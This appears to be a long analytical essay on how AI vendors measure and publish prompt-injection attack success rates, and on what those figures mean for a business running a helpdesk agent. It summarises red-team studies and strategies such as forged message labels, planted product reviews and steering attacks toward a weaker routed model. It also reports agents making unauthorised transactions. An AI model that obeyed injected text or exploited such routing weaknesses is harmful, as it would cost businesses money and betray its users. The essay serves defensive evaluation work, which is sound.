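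Even so, another test can rank the same models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests, Luna was the most resistant of the three at 2.94% and Sol the least at 3.77%.

### One weak model behind a router

Suppose the helpdesk firm's platform uses a router that sends 90% of emails to a model with an attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt, and the other 10% to a model with a rate of 8.5%. These figures borrow the two ends of the Arena's range purely as an illustration, and do not describe any real platform. The blended rate is

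0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8.5% = 0.45% + 0.85% = 1.3%

The second model handles a tenth of the emails but accounts for 0.85 of the 1.3 percentage points, or about 65% of the successful attacks. Making the main model perfect would lower the blended rate only to 0.85%, while dropping the weaker model would lower it to 0.5%. A vendor that publishes results only for its main model therefore describes about a third of the firm's risk.

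The firm would struggle to discover this by testing. If it sent its agent 30 attacks, only three on average would reach the weaker model. About two times in three, none of the 30 would succeed (0.987³⁰ ≈ 0.68), and the firm might conclude that its agent was safe. If the platform labeled each answer with the model that wrote it, the firm could see that it had barely tested one of the two models.

The sum also holds only if the router ignores an email's content, unlike ChatGPT's automatic switch, which looks for complex questions. If the helpdesk platform sends simple requests to its cheaper model, and that is the weaker one, an attacker can write simple emails so that every attempt has an 8.5% chance of success.

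### Does the application matter more?

A platform vendor could object that the model matters less than what the integrator builds around it. The best support for this is *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 37 applications. Thirty used real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) from customised versions of ChatGPT, and the other seven were standard laboratory tasks such as spam detection. The study combined each application with 185 tasks that an attacker might want done and 21 ways of asking for them, for a total of 143,745 queries per model.

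Attack success rates varied about tenfold between applications but only about twofold between models. On Meta's Llama 3, attacks succeeded about 6% of the time against a spam detector and about 63% of the time against a companion chatbot with an anime persona. The average was 32% for the real prompts and 12% for the laboratory tasks. Across the same applications, the averages for the four models ranged from 17% for GPT-4o-mini to 32% for Mixtral.

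I would not apply that comparison to the helpdesk agent. None of the four models was a leading one, so the study could not have found a gap like the one between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also defined success broadly. It counted any attack in which the model carried out the planted task without refusing, and many of the tasks were harmless, such as analysing sales of electric cars. A companion chatbot is meant to discuss any topic, so there is little reason for it to decline such tasks. On Llama 3, harmless tasks succeeded 48% of the time, against 13% for tasks that broke the developers' usage policies. The applications had no tools, so no attack could have issued a refund.

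Upgrading to a newer model doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. In the study, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-5-mini, compared with 17% against GPT-4o-mini, an older model from the same developer.

It also found that how well a defence in the application works can depend on the model. Cui and colleagues added an instruction telling the model not to follow any request unrelated to its task. This cut the attack success rate from 19% to 6% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 30% to 24% on Llama 3. An integrator that had tested the instruction on GPT-4o-mini would get less protection than it expected if its vendor switched to Llama 3.

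Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, got more encouraging results from a similar defence. It ran 11 models in the same harness and planted one fixed message in the tools' output. On one of its two tests, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% for two models to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. A short policy in the prompt, which told the agent to treat tool output as data, cut Inkling's rate to 1.1%. The policy helped GPT-OSS-120B less, lowering its rate on the second test only from 38.6% to 11.6%.

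Those results come from a single attack that never changed, and Reflection AI warns that they don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Integrators therefore can't conclude from them that a paragraph of text would make up for most of a weak model's vulnerability to real attackers. With no policy in place, the fixed message succeeded 3.1% of the time against Reflection AI's own model, Beam, whereas an automated attacker from Gray Swan that could keep trying eventually succeeded in most of its scenarios.

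### The same model in a different chatbot

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) separates the model from the application more cleanly. It examined 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. These plugins closely resemble the helpdesk firm's agent builder.

Many of the plugins handled messages carelessly. Each message to a commercial model should carry a label for its source: the developer's system prompt, the assistant's own earlier replies, the user, or a tool. Model developers train their models to give the most authority to the system prompt and the least to tool output. Eight plugins, on about 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it, so a visitor could forge messages under a label with more authority. Fifteen could pull in text from the website without separating the owner's words from customers'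 reviews, and seven of those passed it to the model as system messages. Out of 100 random online shops using the most popular plugin, 13 had chatbots that were already reading customer reviews.

The researchers then rebuilt the plugins' main functions in a laboratory as a sales chatbot for water bottles and tested 11 models in it. In one set of attacks, a visitor tried to make the chatbot send a malicious link to a company's staff through its notification tool. In another, a planted product review was meant to make the chatbot search for a competitor's product and show the results. The table covers four of the models. Each cell is the total from ten runs under each of three system prompts, so the maximum is 30.

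| Model | Visitor's message | Forged assistant message | Review added to the system prompt | Review labeled as tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 30 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 30 | 24 | 10 |

The first column shows how much the model can matter. The chatbot, tool and attack were identical, but the attack always worked on two of the models and never on the other two. Stricter system prompts stopped visitors from getting the chatbot to write code for them, but did not reliably protect its tools.

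The row for Sonnet 4 shows how much the application can matter. The model never obeyed the visitor's message but always obeyed the forged one. It was also far easier to hijack when the planted review was put in the system prompt than when it arrived as tool output.

The ranking of Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 even reverses depending on the attack. Haiku could not resist attacks from an ordinary visitor, but it ignored every planted review, including those that fooled Sonnet. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following extra instructions in a system prompt, and so are easier to mislead there. These are small experiments on old models, with a handful of attack wordings, and the exact counts would surely change today. But they still show that which model is safest may depend on how the application feeds it text.

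For an integrator on someone else's platform, this doesn't help the vendor's case much. The websites' owners didn't decide how their plugin labeled a customer's review, and most plugins' dashboards didn't show them the text the model had read. The helpdesk firm is in the same position, because the agent builder determines where a shopper's email goes in the prompt. So the vendor also built part of what the objection calls "the application."

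### What a model's name is worth

The name has to be exact to be useful. "Claude" would cover both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and "GPT-5.6" covers both Sol and Luna. If a router chooses among several models, the firm needs the name of each one and ideally its share of the traffic, since a model that answers one email in ten may account for most of the successful injections.

If the helpdesk firm knows the exact names of its models, it can find out how well they have resisted determined attackers, and the differences between models are large enough to act on. It can also tell when a change of model has made its own tests out of date. But it can't work out from the names how often its agent will pay a bogus refund, because that also depends on the agent's instructions and tools, how the platform passes emails to the model, and any filters around the model, which the Arena switched off.

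So if the firm learned that some of its emails go to GPT-5.6 Luna, it still wouldn't know its own attack success rate. But it would have good reason to require a person's approval for refunds until it had tested its agent on Luna.

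## What do vendors publish about prompt injection?

A company that knows which model it depends on can look up the model's system card, the developer's report on its testing and safety. Anthropic and OpenAI publish attack success rates for prompt injection in theirs. But some of those rates come from tests with the developer's safeguards switched on, and a company that uses the same model through an API or another company's platform may not have those safeguards.

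### Anthropic's results by surface

Anthropic reports its prompt injection results by surface, the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a code repository, a web browser or a computer screen. VentureBeat drew attention to this format after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That model's system card also separates results by number of attempts and by whether safeguards were on.

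Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the same format. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adjusts its attacks based on what works. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, for 8,000 per run. Anthropic tested each model alone and then with probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The models could reason before acting ("thinking") except in the second row.

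| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, model alone | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking off | 17.44% | 4.11% | 38 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

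Opus 5 without probes resisted Shade better than Opus 4.8 with them, so upgrading the model would have protected a platform's customers better than adding probes to the old one. Turning thinking off more than doubled the attack success rate against Opus 4.8. A platform vendor might well turn it off to save time and money, and the model's name would stay the same.

The probes cut successful attempts by about 70% on Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but by less than 10% on Mythos 5, where the number of breached scenarios rose. The rise is probably chance, since there is no obvious way for a probe to help an attacker. But the reduction varies too much between models for an integrator to estimate the attack success rate with safeguards by applying a standard percentage reduction to the rate without them.

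Shade's results may make the newer models look more resistant than they are. Shade developed its attacks on what Anthropic calls "a previous set of models" and then used them on the latest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, the attacks suited it better than Opus 5, which would account for some of the improvement. However, Anthropic deliberately gave the attacker advantages in this test. Someone attacking a real product seldom knows the target so well, and making 200 attempts would risk detection.

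An average can also hide a weak spot. In the computer-use test, where the agent operates a screen directly, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If Shade made the same number of attempts in each scenario, it succeeded about 7.6% of the time in that one (14 × 0.54%). An integrator whose agent does similar work would want to know which scenario it was.

### Fable 5.1 and its understudy

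The most useful figures for tool use, the surface closest to the helpdesk agent, come from a benchmark that Gray Swan builds from successful attacks in its Arena competitions. Anthropic reasonably adopted it in place of an older Gray Swan test, Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases. But making a test harder can change a model's results even when the model hasn't changed. Between July and September, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%.

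The September figure appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rates were 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The tool-use figure is good news for anyone running a helpdesk agent on Fable 5.1, but it comes from attacks that people wrote against other models, and Anthropic notes that models do worse when competitors have attacked them directly.

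When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, so the test results include this fallback, as users of its products would experience it. The fallback occurred in roughly half of the coding runs and 23% of all runs. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs with a fallback (0.06%) and four of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled alone (0.07%). Anthropic concludes that fallbacks do not make the system easier to attack on this benchmark.

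I think that conclusion is right for the benchmark, but I would not extend it much further. The fallbacks were mostly in coding, where attacks rarely succeeded anyway, and were much less common in computer use, where most of the successful attacks occurred. Shade, which adapts its attacks, did far better against Opus 4.8 than against the newer models. An attacker who could deliberately trigger the fallback and then keep trying might therefore achieve a success rate above 0.06%.

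Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, answers requests with a different mix of models than Fable 5.1 did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Its customers will therefore get answers from the main model more often, and Fable 5.1's results are for a system they no longer use.

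### OpenAI replaces its old tests

OpenAI's first card for GPT-5.6, in June 2026, relied on fixed tests. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on injections arriving through connectors, which link a model to outside services, and 0.910 on function calling, where the model uses tools. In August, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's summary, failure rates were low for direct attacks and higher for attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI had dropped both older tests by the time the card for GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, because recent models had saturated them.

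The helpdesk firm could have used the function-calling score, since its agent works by calling functions. GPT-5.6 Sol also still had plenty of room to improve on its score of 0.910. Retiring the test suits a developer that wants to measure its next model, but customers still on GPT-5.6 can no longer compare this score from one release to the next.

GPT-Red has a big advantage over a fixed test because it can try an attack, see how the model responds and try again. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which attacker and defender models learn by competing. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish the original task, so they can't win by refusing to do anything. Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool.

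By the end of its training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them, and continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 was safer only because it refused more or did less, and found its normal abilities unaffected.

This is an impressive way to improve a model, but it complicates the measurement because OpenAI uses the same attacker to help train the model and to test it. OpenAI partly addresses this by publishing GPT-Red's success rates in environments it held out of training, but a model could still have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style. For its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, where users try to get harmful help from the model, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training.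 It doesn't describe a similar split for prompt injection.

GPT-Red's averages can hide weak spots too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but for one class of direct attack, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", OpenAI says only that success rates are now below 10%, down from more than 95% on GPT-5.1. The true figure may be far lower, but an integrator can't run GPT-Red to find out. OpenAI keeps it internal so that attackers can't use it, which is reasonable.

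### Eighteen times better or three times better?

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published an outside result alongside its own. In OpenAI's own test, the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a threefold improvement.

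Allowing 15 attempts explains little of the difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the single-attempt rates would be about 2.1% and 0.6% instead of 27.0% and 8.5%, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement. Training may have made GPT-6 Astra better at resisting GPT-Red than at resisting people. Gray Swan also picks attacks that have already worked on several models, so its benchmark may be harder because it contains fewer attacks that are easy to resist. The published results don't show which matters more, but an integrator worried about human attackers should plan on the outside figure.

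OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the 8.5%, which is the less flattering number. It allows an unusually close comparison with Anthropic's 1.0% for Fable 5.1, because the two companies used nearly identical versions of the benchmark, with 1,810 and 1,804 attacks. GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 had no protection specific to prompt injection, so if anything the test conditions favoured OpenAI.

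### The newest models

GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's strongest model, but it may not be as robust. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A jailbreak is a different attack from an injection, but this shows that security can get worse in a newer version. An integrator whose platform moves to GPT-6.2 therefore can't assume that GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% still applies.

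Gray Swan has published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, since December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the two Gemini versions 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had come last in the Arena a year earlier, so a developer's reputation can go out of date as quickly as a model's test results.

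Open-weight models did much worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that a company hosting such a model itself needs to know how it behaves by default. The same goes for a platform vendor that hosts one for others. Downloaded weights do not include the developer's classifiers, so the vendor decides what protection to add, and its customers cannot guess what it added.

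The tracker has commercial ties. Gray Swan makes the Shade tool that Anthropic uses, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The ranking gives some support for this, since Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

### Which safeguards come with the API?

Anthropic writes that it runs probes across "many of our products". Claude Code, its coding tool, also has an auto mode, now on by default, which uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls. An attack on Claude Code therefore has to get past both the probes, which check what the model reads, and the classifier, which checks what it does.

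A company that builds its own agent on the API runs the tools in its own harness, so Claude Code's safeguards won't stop a bogus refund, even if the model is the same. Anthropic says the probes cover "many of our products," which may not include API traffic. Unless Anthropic confirms that it does, a company building a coding agent on Opus 4.8 should plan on an attack success rate of 7.03% in a test like Shade's, rather than 2.09%.

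Fallbacks also differ between the app and the API. The Fable 5.1 results include Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but on the API a blocked request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback. Stopping may be safer for prompt injection, because a stopped agent can't pay a refund. But if a platform vendor uses a different fallback model, Anthropic's test doesn't cover that combination.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much the instructions given to a model can affect its behaviour. In simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, OpenAI counted how often an agent did something the user had not intended. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the agent when to stop and ask for approval. The table gives the rates for unauthorised transactions.

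| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

These tests were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and they measured an agent's own mistakes, not attacks. The results still matter to a firm whose agent handles money. OpenAI labels the version with the policy the "default for users", but an integrator or its platform writes its own instructions, which might not include a similar policy. If the helpdesk agent runs on GPT-5.6 Luna without one, the left-hand column is the better guide.

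In both companies' results, the gap between the protected and unprotected versions is much smaller for the newer model. Probes lowered Shade's success rate by 4.9 percentage points against Opus 4.8 but by only 0.4 points against Opus 5. The reduction from the confirmation policy was 30.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra. So an integrator that calls the newest model directly loses relatively little by going without the developer's extra protections, at least on these tests. An integrator on an older or cheaper model has the most to lose, and a platform trying to save money is likely to choose such a model.

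Some safeguards probably do reach API customers. OpenAI says it monitors all tool-using work in GPT-6 Astra's external deployment for misaligned behavior, a description broad enough to include the API. The monitoring looks for cases where the model acts against its instructions or exceeds its authority. OpenAI doesn't present it as a defence against injection, and a refund issued because injected text looked like a request from the shop might not look misaligned.

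Outside tests may be closer to what an integrator will get. When Gray Swan tests other developers' models for comparison with Claude, it uses their public endpoints, with any safeguards those include. Anthropic notes that this limits the comparison, because Claude is tested without its injection safeguards while other models may keep theirs. But an integrator that calls one of those endpoints is buying the same service Gray Swan tested.

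### What platform vendors say about finished products

OpenAI and Anthropic are also platform vendors, and they publish some material about their finished products. In September OpenAI added two appendices to the GPT-6 Astra card. The first covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the second, added late in the month, covers dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. A ChatGPT customer who selects "GPT-6" and gets Sol should start with the Sol and Luna appendix rather than the Astra figures at the front of the card.

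OpenAI also warns that the card's comparison values for previously launched models may come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the values published at launch. The updated values are useful if a platform always runs the latest version, but an integrator whose platform has stayed on the launch version needs the card from launch.

Google takes a different approach in a post about Workspace, its office software. It describes how it looks for new kinds of indirect injection through internal and external programmes, including simulated attacks by human testers, and uses what it learns to improve several layers of defence. This is good evidence that Google takes the problem seriously. But a business that lets Gemini read its mail can't decide how much the assistant should be allowed to do from a list of methods. It needs to know how often attacks get through all the layers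 together.

The helpdesk firm's platform provider could publish such a figure without waiting for a model developer. It knows which models it runs, where it puts incoming emails in the prompt and which filters it has switched on, and it can run test attacks on the whole system. Anthropic's table of results with and without probes would be a sensible template, because it would let customers see how much protection the platform's safeguards add and how much would remain if they failed.

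### Reassuring summaries

Even when a developer publishes the right figure, a busy reader may never reach it. OpenAI's overview of the GPT-6 Astra card accurately describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate. The 8.5% attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark appears much later in a long document. A purchasing manager who read only the overview would not know whether the remaining risk was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

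Anthropic's summaries have the same weakness. The Mythos 5 summary reported "the lowest—that is, best—result yet" on a Gray Swan benchmark, but Shade breached 11 of 40 coding scenarios with probes on. The Fable 5.1 summary calls the model Anthropic's most robust on the external benchmark, while the 4.1% rate for computer use is in the body of the card. Anthropic hasn't hidden these results, but a summary that compares a model only with its predecessors will sound reassuring whenever the model has improved, however much risk remains.

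Cisco, which sells security products, has a different complaint about model cards. It warns that reporting only single-message tests risks "safetywashing". According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco tested 15 models from five developers with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.7% of the time, and the longer attacks 24.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%.

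The study is more relevant to chatbots than to assistants that read email. Its categories include hate speech and specialised advice, which suggests the testers mostly typed requests directly to the models rather than hiding instructions in documents. Cisco's criticism applies less to Anthropic's Shade tests and OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, because they also use attackers that adapt. It does apply to a vendor that runs a list of known attacks once and publishes the resulting percentage.

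### The penalty for candour

A developer that publishes unfavorable results can expect press coverage of them. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with a chart of results from a Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts raised the rate to 33.6%, and a hundred to 63%. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates of up to 92%. The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude Opus 4.5 "resists prompt injections better than rivals" but "still falls to strong ...".

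The headline was fair, and it put Anthropic's lead first. But a developer that had run the same test and not published the result would have had no headline, and its customers might have concluded that its model was safer because they had never seen an alarming number for it. A platform vendor faces the same temptation to withhold results. If it reports that 5% of prompt injection attacks on its helpdesk agents succeed and its competitors publish nothing, shops may choose the competitors instead.

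It is hard to tell how strong this incentive is. One headline is weak evidence of a penalty for publishing, and Anthropic continued to publish detailed results, including the rise in Opus 5's rate on the enlarged benchmark. Good results can also bring favorable attention, as Opus 5's browser tests did when they prompted coverage about whether Anthropic had solved the problem. That may encourage developers to publish only when they expect good results, which would leave integrators with the least information about the most vulnerable models.

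A vendor gains less by withholding its results when others test its models. Anthropic's chart showed its competitors' results along with its own, and its card for Opus 5 gave rates for three GPT-5.6 models. Gray Swan's tracker now ranks models from several developers, so a developer that publishes nothing may still have its models ranked last in public. Companies that build agents don't yet face that pressure from the tracker, because it doesn't rank the platforms they build on those models.

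## What must an attack success rate state before an integrator can use it?

If the helpdesk firm's platform vendor publishes an attack success rate of 3%, the firm still can't tell whether that is good. Gray Swan's Arena competition produced about the same rate, but counting the same results differently could have given 13% or 100%. A more determined attacker or a different model setting could have changed the results themselves.

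### A percentage of what?

Arena participants could send an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. At least one attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios, which makes the success rate by scenario 100%.

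The published rates are per attempt, which suits an integrator better than a rate per submission. People submitted the attacks that looked promising, so the 12.8% success rate per submission partly measures how good they were at spotting a success. The 3.2% rate per attempt is, if anything, slightly low, because nobody judged the roughly 204,000 attempts that weren't submitted, and any success a participant overlooked counts as a failure.

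Choosing between a rate per attempt and a rate per scenario is harder. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The helpdesk agent resembles a single scenario more than an average of 37. The firm can't tell from the average whether its agent is like the 24 scenarios where every attack failed or the 13 where at least one succeeded. In the first case, the firm can relax a little. In the second, the rate it faces is probably nearer 1.4% than 0.5%, assuming attackers spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios.

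A rate by scenario also depends on how many attempts the attackers made, because one success is enough to count a scenario as breached and more attempts can only raise the rate. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 325 per scenario. A vendor that reported 35% after only five attempts per scenario would have a much weaker product.

Readers can misinterpret a per-attempt success rate even when the number of attempts appears beside it. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% with its newest safeguards. That figure is the share of individual attacks that worked, out of those the model encountered. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which a reader might take the 1.4% to mean, could be far higher.

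### From one attempt to 200

The usual way to estimate that chance is to start from the attacker's failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has a p = 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends the helpdesk agent 200 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. Even this low rate per email is a serious risk for a shop with a public address, because an attacker can easily send more emails.

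Real attempts aren't independent, though. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a desktop, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula predicts 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200.

The most likely explanation is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If, for example, each attempt succeeds 80% of the time on two of ten tasks, 3% of the time on six, and never on the other two, the average success rate for one attempt is (2 × 80% + 6 × 3%) / 10 = 17.8%. After 200 attempts at each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the first eight, or about 80% of the tasks. Both figures are close to the real ones, although many other mixtures would also produce similar figures.

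So the formula overstates the danger when tasks differ, and the error grows with the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where one attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Using the formula to estimate a one-attempt rate from a 15-attempt rate has the same problem.

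The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success because it treats p as fixed. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the message may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. An integrator can't know in advance which error will be larger, so a vendor should measure the rate at several points, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and publish all the results. VentureBeat advises security teams to ask for this kind of data and to treat its absence as a risk.

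The Claude Opus 4.6 results also show that a single attack success rate can't describe a model, because the rate depends on the environment and the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. On the desktop, safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so an attacker who kept trying still succeeded more than half the time.

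### Attacks written for the target

The number of attempts matters less if every attempt comes from an old list. In January 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, adapted AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks, to a newer model. Its researchers developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, an article from the research group TAIRC, reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%.

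The model and the percentages in that test are long out of date. But the success rate rose sevenfold with the same model and kind of task, so the difference came from the attacker. The TAIRC article also cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues wrote new attacks against eight published defences and beat each one more than half the time. Some of the defences had presumably looked good against the attacks their inventors tried.

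A fixed list of attacks can still help an integrator detect changes to the platform. If the helpdesk firm saves 50 known attacks and runs them every week, a sudden rise in successes would suggest that the platform has changed. The list doesn't need to represent real attackers for this purpose.

### What did Cisco measure?

An attacker can also adapt during a conversation, because each message can build on the last reply. Cisco's study *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single messages with longer conversations across 15 models. It supports a narrower claim than one about prompt injection, although it is often cited as evidence on that subject and SC Media uses the term throughout its report on the study.

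Conley and Chang sort the single-message attacks they discuss into direct prompt injections and jailbreaks. In both, the attacker is the user, not the author of an email or web page that the model reads. They ran the models without a product's system prompt or filters, and they warn that their prompts may under-represent failures involving tools. A study like this can't show how often a planted email would make an agent pay a refund.

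Comparing single-message and longer attacks doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Single messages succeeded against Amazon's Nova Micro 64.9% of the time, but longer attacks succeeded only 30.9% of the time. An attacker who is allowed more messages can always stop after the first, so allowing more messages can't make a model safer. The two tests must have differed in some other way, most likely in the prompts, since Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates. The rise for GPT-5.4, from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for longer attacks, could also be partly due to different prompts.

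An attack success rate should also state whether it is a share of attacks or of conversations. Cisco made 6,986 longer attacks in 1,456 conversations, nearly five per conversation, and reports the share of attacks that succeeded. The share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

The finding that carries over best to agents is that a model's settings can change the success rate. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of the longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5% in an otherwise identical test. Anthropic saw the same pattern with indirect injection, where turning off thinking more than doubled the success rate against Opus 4.8. Conley and Chang point out that companies further down the chain often can't see such settings. The helpdesk firm might know that its agent runs on Grok 4.1 Fast but not which of the two rates is the better guide.

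### Zero successes, then 60 to 80%

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most of its plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each and had not shown the scenarios to Anthropic. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and the result was the same for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

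As with Opus 5's browser tests, a result of zero doesn't rule out a small true rate. The highest plausible rate is the value of p at which n attacks in a row would all fail only 5% of the time, or (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is close to 3/n, so if 720 independent attempts all fail, the upper bound is about 0.4%.

But the attempts weren't fully independent. An attack that fails on its first run will probably fail on the next nine, because the model reads the same text each time. If all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. For the helpdesk firm, the true bound is therefore somewhere between one successful attack in 250 and one in 25.

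Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble the 72 in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. That made the comparison with OpenAI's model fairer, because no tested model had been the target, but it also meant that nobody had looked for attacks that worked on Opus 5.

The test shows surprisingly little about auto mode because there were almost no successful attacks for it to block. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, had more attacks to block and cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, although Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version.

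An integrator can learn more about the classifier from another experiment in the same post, in which Anthropic gave it 1,053 dangerous commands and it blocked 937. (People who saw the same commands in a permission prompt refused only 143.) So if an attacker got the model to issue dangerous commands, auto mode might let roughly one in nine through. This 11% miss rate is compatible with the 0.00% attack success rate because the 11% is a share of commands that were already dangerous, while the 0.00% is a share of planted attacks, nearly all of which the model had resisted by itself.

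The day after the announcement, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack using a malicious software package and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

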